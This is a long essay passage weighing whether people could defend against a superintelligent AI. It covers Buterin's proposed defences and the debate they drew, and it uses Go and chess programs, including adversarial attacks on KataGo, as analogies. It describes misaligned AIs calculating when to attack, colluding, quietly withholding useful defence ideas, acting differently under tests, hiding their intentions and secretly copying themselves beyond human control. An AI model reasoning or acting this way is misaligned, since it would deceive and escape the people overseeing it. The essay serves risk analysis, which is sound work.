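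He doesn't expect bugs to disappear. Some arise because it's hard to state what people want, and companies will keep tolerating others in software that isn't critical. He wants much higher standards for the systems that keep people alive, including chips made in ways that let others verify them. He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce code free of serious flaws, then superintelligence must be weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. If they can produce such code, it helps the defenders only if some of those copies are working for them.

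Buterin proposes two defences against persuasion. One is a more fragmented media landscape, so that no single system can reach everyone. The other is personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them, so that a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have the help of a slightly less intelligent analyst. He cites a Taiwanese app that already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. The scenario's timetable is too short for everyone to adopt such systems, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies.

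A broad defence is harder to build against persuasion than against airborne disease. Harmful and useful messages both have to reach a person, so a filter has to interpret their content to tell them apart. In the persuasion experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and others, much of AI's advantage came from writing more, faster. A personal AI could match that, but it might miss a manipulation that relied on something only the stronger system had learned about people.

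### Why a partial defence might be enough

Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position may not attack at all if there is a high probability that the attack would at least partly fail. His argument doesn't depend on people coming through an all-out biological war well, and he doesn't claim that they would.

Let V be the value to the AI of complete control, W the value of its current position, and L the value of what it would have after a failed attack. If the AI cares only about the average result, it has an incentive to attack when its chance of success is above (W − L)/(V − L). With V at 100, W at 90 and L at 0, it needs a chance of more than 90%, so modest defences could be enough to deter it. If it expects its operators to replace it soon, W might be only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough for it to attack.

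*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives this as one reason why an AI might gamble on poor odds, and adds that it might also be overconfident. Deterrence therefore depends on the AI's estimate of its chances and on what happens to it if it does nothing, which defenders can influence. Better air filters won't lower that estimate if the AI has a plan that doesn't rely on an airborne attack. But nobody can rehearse conquering the world, and a cautious planner would have some doubt about any plan it had never tested.

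AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written with help from Kokotajlo, tells a story in which deterrence partly works. Two American companies are only a month behind the leader, and one of them builds an AI that is on humanity's side. Two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at 10%, much of which depends on turning people against each other. They help push the world towards war anyway, but when the United States doesn't escalate, they settle for a deal in which they leave Earth alone and get three quarters of the rest of the universe. Kokotajlo found the story somewhat too fast and too optimistic. It shows that a group known for a much grimmer scenario finds this one plausible when rivals are close, though it isn't evidence that a real AI would bargain.

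### Buterin's three preconditions

Buterin says his defences can protect more than a small community of hobbyists only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier, and he supports the other two with his arguments about software and persuasion.

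Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that meeting these conditions could prevent a single knockout blow, but did not agree that it could stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. A French power grid that no superintelligence could hack would not save France from an army of robots built by the combined industries of the US and China. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words.

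Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that local police could hold out against a national military. He suggested that the military might use AI systems from several companies, so that no single system commanded all of it. But if all of them were misaligned, he expected them to join forces against humanity and share the gains. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and expose the others. People can make their promises believable through courts and contracts, which an AI plotting to break the law can't use. Finnveden favoured offering such deals, but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer enough, even if doing so would save them.

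### If the adversary builds the defences

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures in time. His main objection is that he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors during 2028, so nearly all the new technology comes from misaligned AIs, and nobody ever learns how to make the loyal personal assistants that Buterin wants.

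Abram Demski adds that these AIs could fail to produce any defence that would hinder them, or produce a poor version of it. He doubts that hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

Davidson thought people might catch an AI doing this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out only the ones that would work, and that people would never agree on whether the omission was sinister. He conceded a little when Finnveden pointed out that an AI company's whole staff would have far more power over its AI than a few campaigners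 have over a company. Kokotajlo said the situation would be different if everyone there distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

Davidson's test also can't detect that an AI withheld an idea unless the experts had the same idea. It works best for defences people can already name, such as clean air. That is a reason to start on those defences before anyone has to rely on a superintelligence for advice.

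### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. Davidson replied that a takeover and the defences against it would both require years of physical construction, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. He also sees this as a reason not to merge all the AI companies into one project, since if they stay separate, any one that solves alignment could protect everyone.

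Whether he is right depends on how much the adversary has to build. Suppose the defences take three years to install at a steady pace, and the defenders start six months after the adversary starts preparing. If the adversary also needs three years, the defences will be 83% complete when it is ready. If it needs only nine months, they will be 8% complete. A robot army would take a long time to build, but a disease or a computer attack might need very little construction, and these are the attacks that require defenders to fit out whole cities. Defences installed before the contest begins avoid this problem.

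Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would build such defences. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example shows only that people are slow to build defences, not that the defences would fail, but Buterin's plan needs them to be built in time and to work. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more hopeful about how society would react. He points out that people could have stopped the book's fictional AI at each obstacle it gets past, for instance with tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories. He also thinks it unrealistic that nobody in the story would suspect an AI.

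### Attacks outside the named classes

Even if friendly AIs built all of Buterin's defences in time, those defences would cover only disease, hacking and persuasion. Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan we can come up with. Kokotajlo makes a similar point when he lists ways a friendly AI might lose, including that the stronger AI thinks of a strategy the friendly one missed.

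Layers of defence help only against attacks that have to get through them. Buterin's measures compound against a single class of attack, but the adversary can choose the class with the weakest defences. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this the "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one area that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails. Suppose the defences against disease, hacking and persuasion each have an independent 90% chance of holding. If the adversary can try all three, the chance that they all hold is about 73%, not counting any class of attack that nobody has named.

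Defenders could respond by going after dangerous AIs instead of protecting every possible target. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and turn it against people. Kokotajlo would also prefer armour where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't dress everyone in body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not. But friendly AIs would be at a disadvantage in pursuing dangerous ones, because they would have to obey laws that their opponents could ignore. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people might not trust friendly AIs enough to let them act.

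The named defences can still help despite Demski's objection. A superintelligence's best plan may be better than any we would think of and still depend on a disease, a software flaw or a deceived official, and defences against these would then hinder it. They may not affect a plan that uses none of these. Blocking the known classes of attack helps most if the remaining plans are slow, expensive or easy to notice, and very little if the adversary has a dozen others that are nearly as good.

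## What Go and chess programs show about unexpected moves

People who argue that a smarter adversary would be unpredictable often cite one move from a five-game match of Go played in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The match was between Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo won 4–1.

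### Move 37

On the 37th move of game two, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a black stone diagonally next to one of Lee's white stones, on the side nearer the centre of the board. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory along the side while the attacker gains influence over the centre. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, which puts their own stone on the fourth, but AlphaGo played one line higher, on the fifth. By conventional teaching this was a bad trade, because it let Lee secure an extra row of territory.

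According to a LessWrong discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 was a misclick, then said that such moves were known to be bad, and only later changed their minds. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo won the game, and its makers regard the move as critical.

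Accounts of the match often say that move 37 had a one in ten thousand chance. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls this the chance of the move "being used", without saying by whom. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* specifies that it was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would make the move. It doesn't measure how well a person could have predicted AlphaGo's choice. For this one move, guessing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been a better guide than a good model of human players, because a random guess had about a 0.3% chance of being right, thirty times the program's figure.

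AlphaGo played the move anyway because the estimate only told it where to look first. One neural network, which DeepMind had trained on human games, suggested moves. Another estimated who would win from a given position. A search then tried out possible continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum of its estimated value so far and a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + n),

where P is the probability that a human would play the move and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose humans would choose some other move half the time. Once the search has tried that move 4,999 times, its bonus is no larger than that of an untried move with a P of one in ten thousand. From then on, the estimated values count for more than human habits.

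Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value, and that the program must have learned this by playing against itself. Bailey adds that chance played a part, because a second copy of AlphaGo trained the same way might never have come across moves of this kind. So nobody could have predicted the move, even from a complete description of how DeepMind built the program.

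### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in game four, Lee played an unexpected move of his own. AlphaGo was in a strong position when, on move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the centre. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) recounts that AlphaGo replied with a mistake and Lee won. According to Google DeepMind, this move too had a one in ten thousand chance of being played.

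Because the formula gave Lee's move such a small bonus, the search may have tried it only a few times or not at all, leaving the program unprepared for it. Bailey found nothing in DeepMind's technical paper to suggest that AlphaGo tried every legal move even once. In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said the team had fixed the weakness and the program would now keep its lead after move 78. If he was right, there was a good reply to Lee's move and AlphaGo had missed it.

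The stronger player could therefore also be surprised and lose to a move it had barely considered. This didn't happen often, though, and Lee lost the other four games.

In game five, AlphaGo made another strange move, its 48th. The commentator Michael Redmond thought it looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four, while Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that it might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won, but that doesn't show whether the move was good, since a player can make a mistake and still win.

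### What professionals learned from the programs

Go players have since had years to study moves like these. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. They built an index of decision quality from the difference.

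The index barely rose in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, then climbed. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to the records. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier.

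The players had apparently learned some of the reasons behind the program's moves, rather than just memorising the moves themselves. Shin and colleagues found that human moves had improved even when they left out the 40% or so that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although memorising the right replies at that stage is impractical because 99% of games have diverged from every earlier game by move 21.

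Other things also changed after 2016, so a comparison of before and after can't prove that the programs were responsible. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. The article also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

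The programs remained far ahead of human players. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about Go. Within months that version lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and says that no human has exceeded 3,900. Under the rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win very roughly one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

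This is good evidence for the weak claim, because professionals had strong reasons to look for better moves and still missed, for decades, many that they could have played well. It gives little support to the strong claim, because once professionals had seen the moves, they learned to use them and to find similar ones.

However, they could see the program's estimate of how likely each move was to win. Someone who accepts a move because a trusted program rates it highly has an easier task than a defender judging an adversary's plan alone. Accepting a move is also easier than explaining it. The person who began the LessWrong discussion of move 37 offered up to $100 for a really good explanation.

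### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts could learn ideas that the program had found on its own. They looked for "concepts", which were patterns in the program's internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and that fitted the program's own games better than human games. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest.

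Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each tried to solve positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, along with the main lines it had calculated, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
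|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The sample of four grandmasters was very small, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The researchers also say that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for more unusual moves in general.

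In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one line of play, White could then give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

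In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) noted that after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. They had considered the right move and misjudged it. A defender could likewise think of an attack and wrongly decide that it wouldn't work.

The experiment supports the weak claim, since some of the best players in the world missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first and more than half even after the lesson. It also shows that they could follow at least some of the program's plans once they saw the lines. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could understand, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to a weaker program.

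### A blind spot in a superhuman program

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professionals, can be led into a mistake that an amateur would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversary programs purely to beat it. The first tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

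This adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people used the method to beat several other leading programs. So a player with much greater overall ability can still lose to an opponent who knows about a serious blind spot.

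Finding KataGo's weakness was much harder than using it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The adversary found it by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's network for a move in any position, so predicting KataGo's moves didn't require greater skill at Go. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

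Defenders could copy this method only if they had a version of the dangerous AI that they could safely test repeatedly. Its developers might have one, but a misaligned AI might recognise the tests and behave differently, which KataGo could not do. An adversary could also use the method against the defenders. If it obtained the AI systems guarding a network, it could practise on copies of them until it found something they overlooked.

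### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired version, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, they made KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

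| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
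| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones to set up the recapture of one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule. The attack needed only 6% as much computing as the program it beat.

The repairs made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little compute. In the nine-round contest, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against. It failed when the next adversary used a ring of a different size or put different stones inside it. These variations look much alike to a person and are no harder to handle. KataGo's training, like ordinary paranoia, had blocked attacks one at a time and never covered the whole class.

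A much larger collection of attacks might fix this, but finding attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The researchers also suggest training a program against many different strategies instead of mainly against itself.

### What a board game leaves out

Go is a rich domain, but it offers unusually good conditions for foreseeing an opponent's play. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and anyone can list the legal moves, which included Move 37. The move surprised experts because they failed to see where it would lead, though they could find out more by playing on. Go and chess demonstrate the weak claim about as clearly as any evidence could.

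Go and chess can't demonstrate the strong claim, because both sides have all the rules. The early-ending trick against KataGo comes closest, because it relied on a computer scoring rule that gives a player no points for an area with enemy stones still in it. Human players usually agree to remove stones that have no chance of surviving. But KataGo had trained under the computer rule, so it wasn't missing any rules.

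Grandmasters' ability to follow AlphaZero's plans isn't much evidence against the strong claim, since no chess plan can depend on an unknown law of nature. Games may also lead us to overestimate how inventive an adversary could be. AlphaGo practised against itself millions of times under the same rules it would face in Seoul. Nobody has an equally accurate simulation of the physical world, so a planner there may have much more trouble working out which surprising plans would succeed.

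## How large a handicap superior play can overcome

Someone with far more resources than their opponent may be able to win without foreseeing the opponent's moves, because they can survive several surprises. Chess games at odds, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, are one way to measure how much the extra resources help.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal asked how many pieces the engine Stockfish would have to give up before he could beat it. He put his Elo rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. Under the Elo formula, he should score about one point per 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

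Chess teachers usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Each side therefore starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points, titotal against Stockfish | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 50% |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 2% |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | 0% |

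The samples are small. He played ten games at queen odds and describes only four at two-bishop odds. At rook odds he lost about twenty games before he drew one, and needed about thirty more to win one. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it usually sits in the corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

At queen odds, he tried to avoid serious blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. Trading all the bishops and knights leaves the material count at 27 to 18, which raises his advantage from 30% to 50% and leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. He still often fell for its traps and sometimes lost several pawns or a whole piece, but he could lose that much and still win.

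titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and who thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight. titotal concluded that there is always some gap in resources too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have an advantage of that size, and a less intelligent AI on their side might then be enough to defeat it. He admitted that his games provide very little evidence about how large the advantage would need to be.

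Extra resources also help only a player who knows how to use them. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen. He quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level (the title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

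### Why Stockfish was an easy opponent

Many readers of the LessWrong copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that Stockfish is bad at playing from behind. It chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against the best replies, so its search gives little preference to moves that the opponent would find difficult to answer.

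Suppose a chess engine can choose between a solid move, after which an amateur will win 95% of the time, and a trap that loses immediately to one correct reply but wins against any other. If the amateur would find that reply 60% of the time, the engine has a 40% chance of winning with the trap and at most 5% with the solid move. An engine that assumes perfect replies will still reject the trap. One commenter compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a dangerous design to a biology laboratory because it assumes the staff would understand what the design was for.

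Human players far weaker than Stockfish have overcome large handicaps by making positions complicated and relying on their opponents to go wrong. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton gave up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game and still reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, reached 2500 in a similar series.

Stockfish's developers had also built and tested it for ordinary chess, so opening positions with a missing queen were unfamiliar to it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, had a similar problem. The project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the standard networks played as though missing bishops were still on the board, and neglected the weaknesses that the bishops' absence left among their pawns.

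The project's volunteers dealt with both problems. They trained a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Joshi (2025, *Search-contempt*) then changed how the program searches.

Like AlphaGo, Leela normally spends more of its search on the replies that turn out to be strongest, so the longer it searches, the closer its simulated opponent comes to perfect play. Joshi's version fixes the proportions of the opponent's replies after a set number of tries. If three of the first ten tries went to the only reply that refutes a trap, the program keeps assuming a 30% chance of that reply, even if further search shows that the other replies lose. It still searches its own moves in full.

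Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, win rate | Joshi's search, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program played worse when it searched for too long, because it came to reject the moves that gave it the best practical chances. Only the search varied in this comparison, so it is better evidence about the effect of assuming that the opponent replies perfectly than the results of the retrained networks, which also had more experience of playing with missing pieces.

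A Lichess blog post, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, shows the result in practice. Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens its position, and steers towards pawn structures that people rarely see. The post also explains the risk of this approach by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays paper will beat an opponent who always plays rock, but will lose once the opponent notices. Leela's tricks could likewise fail against a player who made fewer mistakes than Leela was trained for.

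### Results against strong players

Engines used to struggle when they gave odds to grandmasters. Marcogio9 gives the engine Komodo Dragon's record in three matches that it started without a knight as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. In March 2024 Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara at the same odds, but after specialised training it beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

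The table gives some of the later results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. The times are the minutes each human player had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after each move.

| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Human thinking time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world no. 2 | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
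| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

VnExpress covered the Benjamin match, and The Spectator covered the Nakamura match. The last three rows are the project's own figures, published by Kaufman, a project member who runs the programs on his home computers.

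Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds in the November 2025 match, drew 8 and lost 5. It moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. Prize money gave the players a reason to take the games seriously. Twelve of the seventeen who played at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest. The same page lists Leela's blitz record against top-50 grandmasters as 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura expected a rook to help him much more than a knight, but he lost the rook-odds match too, by 9.5–4.5.

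In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could score above 50% over thirty consecutive blitz games, with Leela playing without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Xiong then won 20–14. Nobody else scored above 50%, and the runner-up, international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds.

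In titotal's games against Stockfish without its queen, the engine performed like a player rated about 720, according to the rating formula. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player would need a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even with Leela at queen odds in five-minute games. The comparison is rough, because titotal doesn't mention playing against a clock. But it suggests that a defender can greatly underestimate a safe margin by measuring it against an opponent that wasn't built to play from behind.

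The general claim that some handicaps are too large for superior play to overcome still holds. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of games on Lichess, had played about fifteen normal games of chess in their life. They beat Leela after nine or so attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The analysis suggests that public statistics overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and those who keep playing often copy Leela's fast pace and make more mistakes.

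### Thinking time and practice

Leela's performance rating at rook odds, which combines its score with the strength of its opponents, was 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in the longer games in Jerusalem. Kaufman concludes that the extra time improved the humans' play by about 600 Elo points. This is only an estimate because the two groups of players were very different, but the matches at knight odds also suggest that humans do better with more time. Benjamin won a knight-odds match with an hour on the clock. Nakamura, a much stronger player, lost heavily at the same odds in three-minute games, although he faced a later version of the program.

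The chess programmer Whittington (2026) argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz proves nothing because people make stupid mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that longer matches were harder to organise and easier to cheat in, but accepted that the programs would rate several hundred points lower in slow games.

Even with plenty of time, the players in Jerusalem had to play very accurately to beat Leela at rook odds. Nobody who did so scored below 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which is based on Stockfish's assessment of each player's moves, and some who scored 90–92% lost. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then won through further small errors. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes Nakamura: "It's like I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." Kaufman says that masters can usually spot the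 tactics involved if they have time, so the players mostly missed plans they could have recognised.

Mistakes use up a material lead. A nine-point lead lasts 90 moves if the player who has it loses a tenth of a point per move on average, but only 18 moves if they lose half a point. Real leads shrink less evenly, since one blunder can lose a queen. Thinking time helps the side with more pieces by reducing the average loss per move, and trades help by bringing the end of the game closer. Leela plays for a long, complicated game, and players in the queen-for-knight challenge needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

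KataGo's main developer, commenting on titotal's experiment, described the same pattern in Go. In some of KataGo's training games, one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides had this information. The side with more search learned to prefer positions where its opponent was likely to make mistakes, while the other learned to prefer simple positions. Defenders who expect an adversary to outthink them have a similar reason to keep critical systems simple, even if that makes them somewhat less efficient.

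Practice also mattered. Xiong lost to the program on his first day, and said that having already played many one-minute games at full queen odds had helped him. By December 2025 Leela's odds programs had played over a million games on Lichess, so people had many chances to learn how the programs play.

### What chess leaves out

Chess players can see all of each other's pieces, but a defender may not know how much money, computing power or human help an AI has, and so could wrongly believe they have a large advantage. Hidden information can also protect defenders. One LessWrong commenter doubted that any amount of calculation would reveal the position of every nuclear submarine.

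Unlike chess pieces, soldiers, engineers and officials can change sides. A defection changes the gap between the sides by twice the defector's value, because one side loses what the other gains. If the stronger side's rook could defect at queen odds, a lead of 39 points to 30 would become a deficit of 34 to 35. A new technology could also make much of the defenders' equipment useless, whereas a chess player cannot invent a new piece during the game. titotal himself listed defections, secrets and new technology, and thought all three favour the more intelligent side.

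Leela also has to wait for its opponent to move. Another commenter pointed out that a fast AI might take a thousand actions in the time a person needs for one. People got their 600 points in Jerusalem because the rules guaranteed them ninety minutes. Defenders are guaranteed time only if the adversary's plan includes slow steps, or if they have arranged delays it can't avoid.

At rook odds, titotal lost some fifty games before he won one, but humanity might not survive its first loss. The adversary might also have only one attempt, though it could rehearse parts of its plan, such as deceiving one person.

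### An adversary that waits

Leela starts each game with pieces missing because the rules require it. Several readers told titotal that a real adversary would hide its intentions until it was ahead. An adversary that is cleverer than its opponents but has fewer resources can make alliances, gather resources secretly and behave well. One of these readers thought that stories in which the adversary fights from a hopeless position make it play worse than a human would in its place.

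This objection is serious because the adversary could choose to attack when the defenders' lead was smallest. Defenders would have to notice the threat before then, and detecting deception depends more on skill than on resources. But an AI that expects its operators to replace it can't wait long, and the defences might improve faster than its position.

titotal's answer is that the gap could be enormous if people did catch it early. It might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for electricity and servers, which he compares to trying to outthink a missile. One of his readers was not convinced that a large lead is enough. Strategy games often give their computer players extra resources at the harder settings, and people still beat them reliably. Those computer players use their resources badly, however, and competent defenders might do better.

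Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A chess player with only a king left, for example, can't checkmate anyone. An AI would be in a comparable position if people controlled every computer it could run on and were willing to switch them off. But if it had secretly copied itself to a computer outside their control, they would overestimate its handicap.

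## Molecular nanotechnology as a test of what physics allows

Defenders often don't know whether anyone could ever build a proposed technology. Board games leave out this difficulty, because everyone at a Go match knows that the program's next move will be legal. The most disputed example in the debate about superintelligence is molecular nanotechnology, the idea of machines smaller than a cell that build things by joining molecules one at a time. Yudkowsky has often used it to illustrate what a superintelligence might do. Scientists have argued about it for decades, so it is a good test of how well people can judge feasibility in advance.

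### Drexler's proposal

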